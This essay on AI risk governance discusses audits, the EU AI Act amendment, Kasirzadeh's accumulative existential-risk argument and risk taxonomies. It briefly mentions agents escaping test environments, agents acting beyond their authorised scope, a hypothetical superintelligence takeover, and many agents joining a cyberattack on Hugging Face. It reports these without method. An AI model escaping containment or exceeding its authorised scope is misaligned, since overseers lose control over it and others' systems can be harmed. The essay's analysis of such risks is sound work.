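Independent audits are the most promising remedy to use across different AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the dispute about "normal" AI support auditing. An outside auditor could give a hiring program CVs that differ only in the name, ask an image generator to undress a person in a photograph, check whether agents can escape a test environment, or see how a model answers questions about dangerous germs. One law could require all these audits and protect the auditors from retaliation.

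The audits would still require different expertise. The person checking the CVs needs to know discrimination law and statistics, while the person checking the answers about germs needs to be a biologist with security clearance. No audit of this kind would do much to prevent the loss of entry-level jobs. A program that drafts contracts accurately, fairly and securely would pass every test, and those same qualities might lead a law firm to hire fewer junior lawyers.

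The EU's single law on AI shows how one set of institutions can treat harms separately, and what can go wrong when they do. The amendment that banned AI systems that undress people in images also postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation and ban nudification apps to protect citizens*, a European Commission press release, lists employment among the areas affected. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, a year after the ban takes effect. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools in One Stroke* (2026) describes the amendment as relaxing enforcement timelines while adding a new prohibited practice. Asking only whether Europe had become stricter about AI would hide the fact that it tightened the rules on fake images while delaying those on employment by sixteen months.

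### When harms combine

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers an argument for a single frame that doesn't require the harms to have a common cause. She writes about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She calls the usual view decisive because it expects one abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative view she contrasts with it, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

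Her main illustration takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to know what to believe. Surveillance has destroyed much of their trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack larger networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too divided and distrustful to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

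The two views differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to almost every important system, and each resource it gained would help it gain more. In the accumulative case there are many sources, each affecting only some parts of society at first, and the danger comes from the connections between them. Perrow explained the accident at Three Mile Island in a similar way, though he was concerned with pumps and valves and Kasirzadeh is concerned with the world's institutions. Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling might apply here too. For example, a country could make sure its hospitals can run for weeks without the national grid.

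The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how harms could combine but not that they are likely to. A scenario that needs so many things to go wrong is less probable than any one of them, although many other scenarios might end the same way. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because the same connected world developed and distributed vaccines within about a year.

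She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks this complexity makes the model more realistic, and she wants researchers to build simulations and look for warning signs. She leaves it to them to find the critical thresholds. Until they do, a government that accepts her argument will know to watch for accumulating harm but won't know what level is critical.

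Two of the five harms might combine unnoticed. Suppose companies stop hiring beginners in computer security because AI can do their work. Ten years later, there may be too few experienced people to deal with agents that attack other companies' systems. An economist studying only the jobs would miss this, as would an engineer studying only the agents. Kasirzadeh uses the term "risk fragmentation problem" for gaps like this one between separate ways of assessing risk.

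To see the connection, though, one has to know specific facts about both harms, such as how long it takes to train a security expert, and not just that AI was involved in both. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore supports studying the harms together without treating them as one. Accordingly, she proposes separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they learn, along with central, international oversight of the most advanced AI.

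This two-level plan is a possible answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that governments can't easily compromise. They accept that their concerns roughly match her accumulative risks, but they think these risks are unlikely to be existential and blame them more on the current path of capitalism than on attackers. They would probably object that her central level concentrates power. The two approaches conflict most directly over whether anyone should be free to publish an open-weight model, a question she doesn't answer.

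### Eight risks or 1,725

Two recent classifications cover all or nearly all of these harms without reducing them to one problem. The first is in Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use is intentionally using AI to cause harm, malfunctions are failures or behaviour outside a system's intended limits, and systemic risks come from widespread use across society. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists eight risks under these headings, including cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on the labour market.

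The second classification is much larger. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled *The AI Risk Repository* from risks in other people's classifications and have kept adding to it. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort these into seven domains, with 24 subdomains, and separately record whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use.

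| Harm | International AI Safety Report 2026 | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by hiring software | Perhaps malfunctions (reliability) | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Sexual images made without consent | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Agents acting outside their authorised scope | Malfunctions (loss of control) | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
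| Help with biological weapons | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Lost entry-level work | Systemic risks | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |

The three categories are easy to remember and help identify remedies, since malicious use calls for action against a wrongdoer while a malfunction calls for a repair. But they fit some cases badly. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, but no person seems to have intended the cyberattack on Hugging Face. Discrimination isn't among the eight risks. It might count as a problem of reliability, but a program can discriminate by reliably reproducing an employer's past prejudices.

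The Repository's causal questions are better for hiring software because they separate iTutorGroup's rule, which a person set on purpose, from a bias that a model learned from data, although both belong to the same domain. But the researchers acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI systems acting together, and they put 21 percent of the coded risks in an "other" category because the cause was joint or unclear.

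More subdivisions don't always make a taxonomy more precise. One of the Repository's subdomains covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and its examples include both plagiarised essays and humiliating sexual images. A university can deal with plagiarised essays by setting a different kind of exam, but that wouldn't help with the images. Another subdomain groups cyberattacks with biological weapons, while the International AI Safety Report lists them separately.

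The Repository is most useful for finding what other lists leave out. When its first version appeared in 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough existing framework missed about 30 percent of the risks found across the whole set. Slattery and colleagues also found that only 7 percent of the 74 frameworks in their current collection mention risks from several AI systems acting together. That figure measures how often people have written about these risks and is a poor guide to how serious they are, since hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
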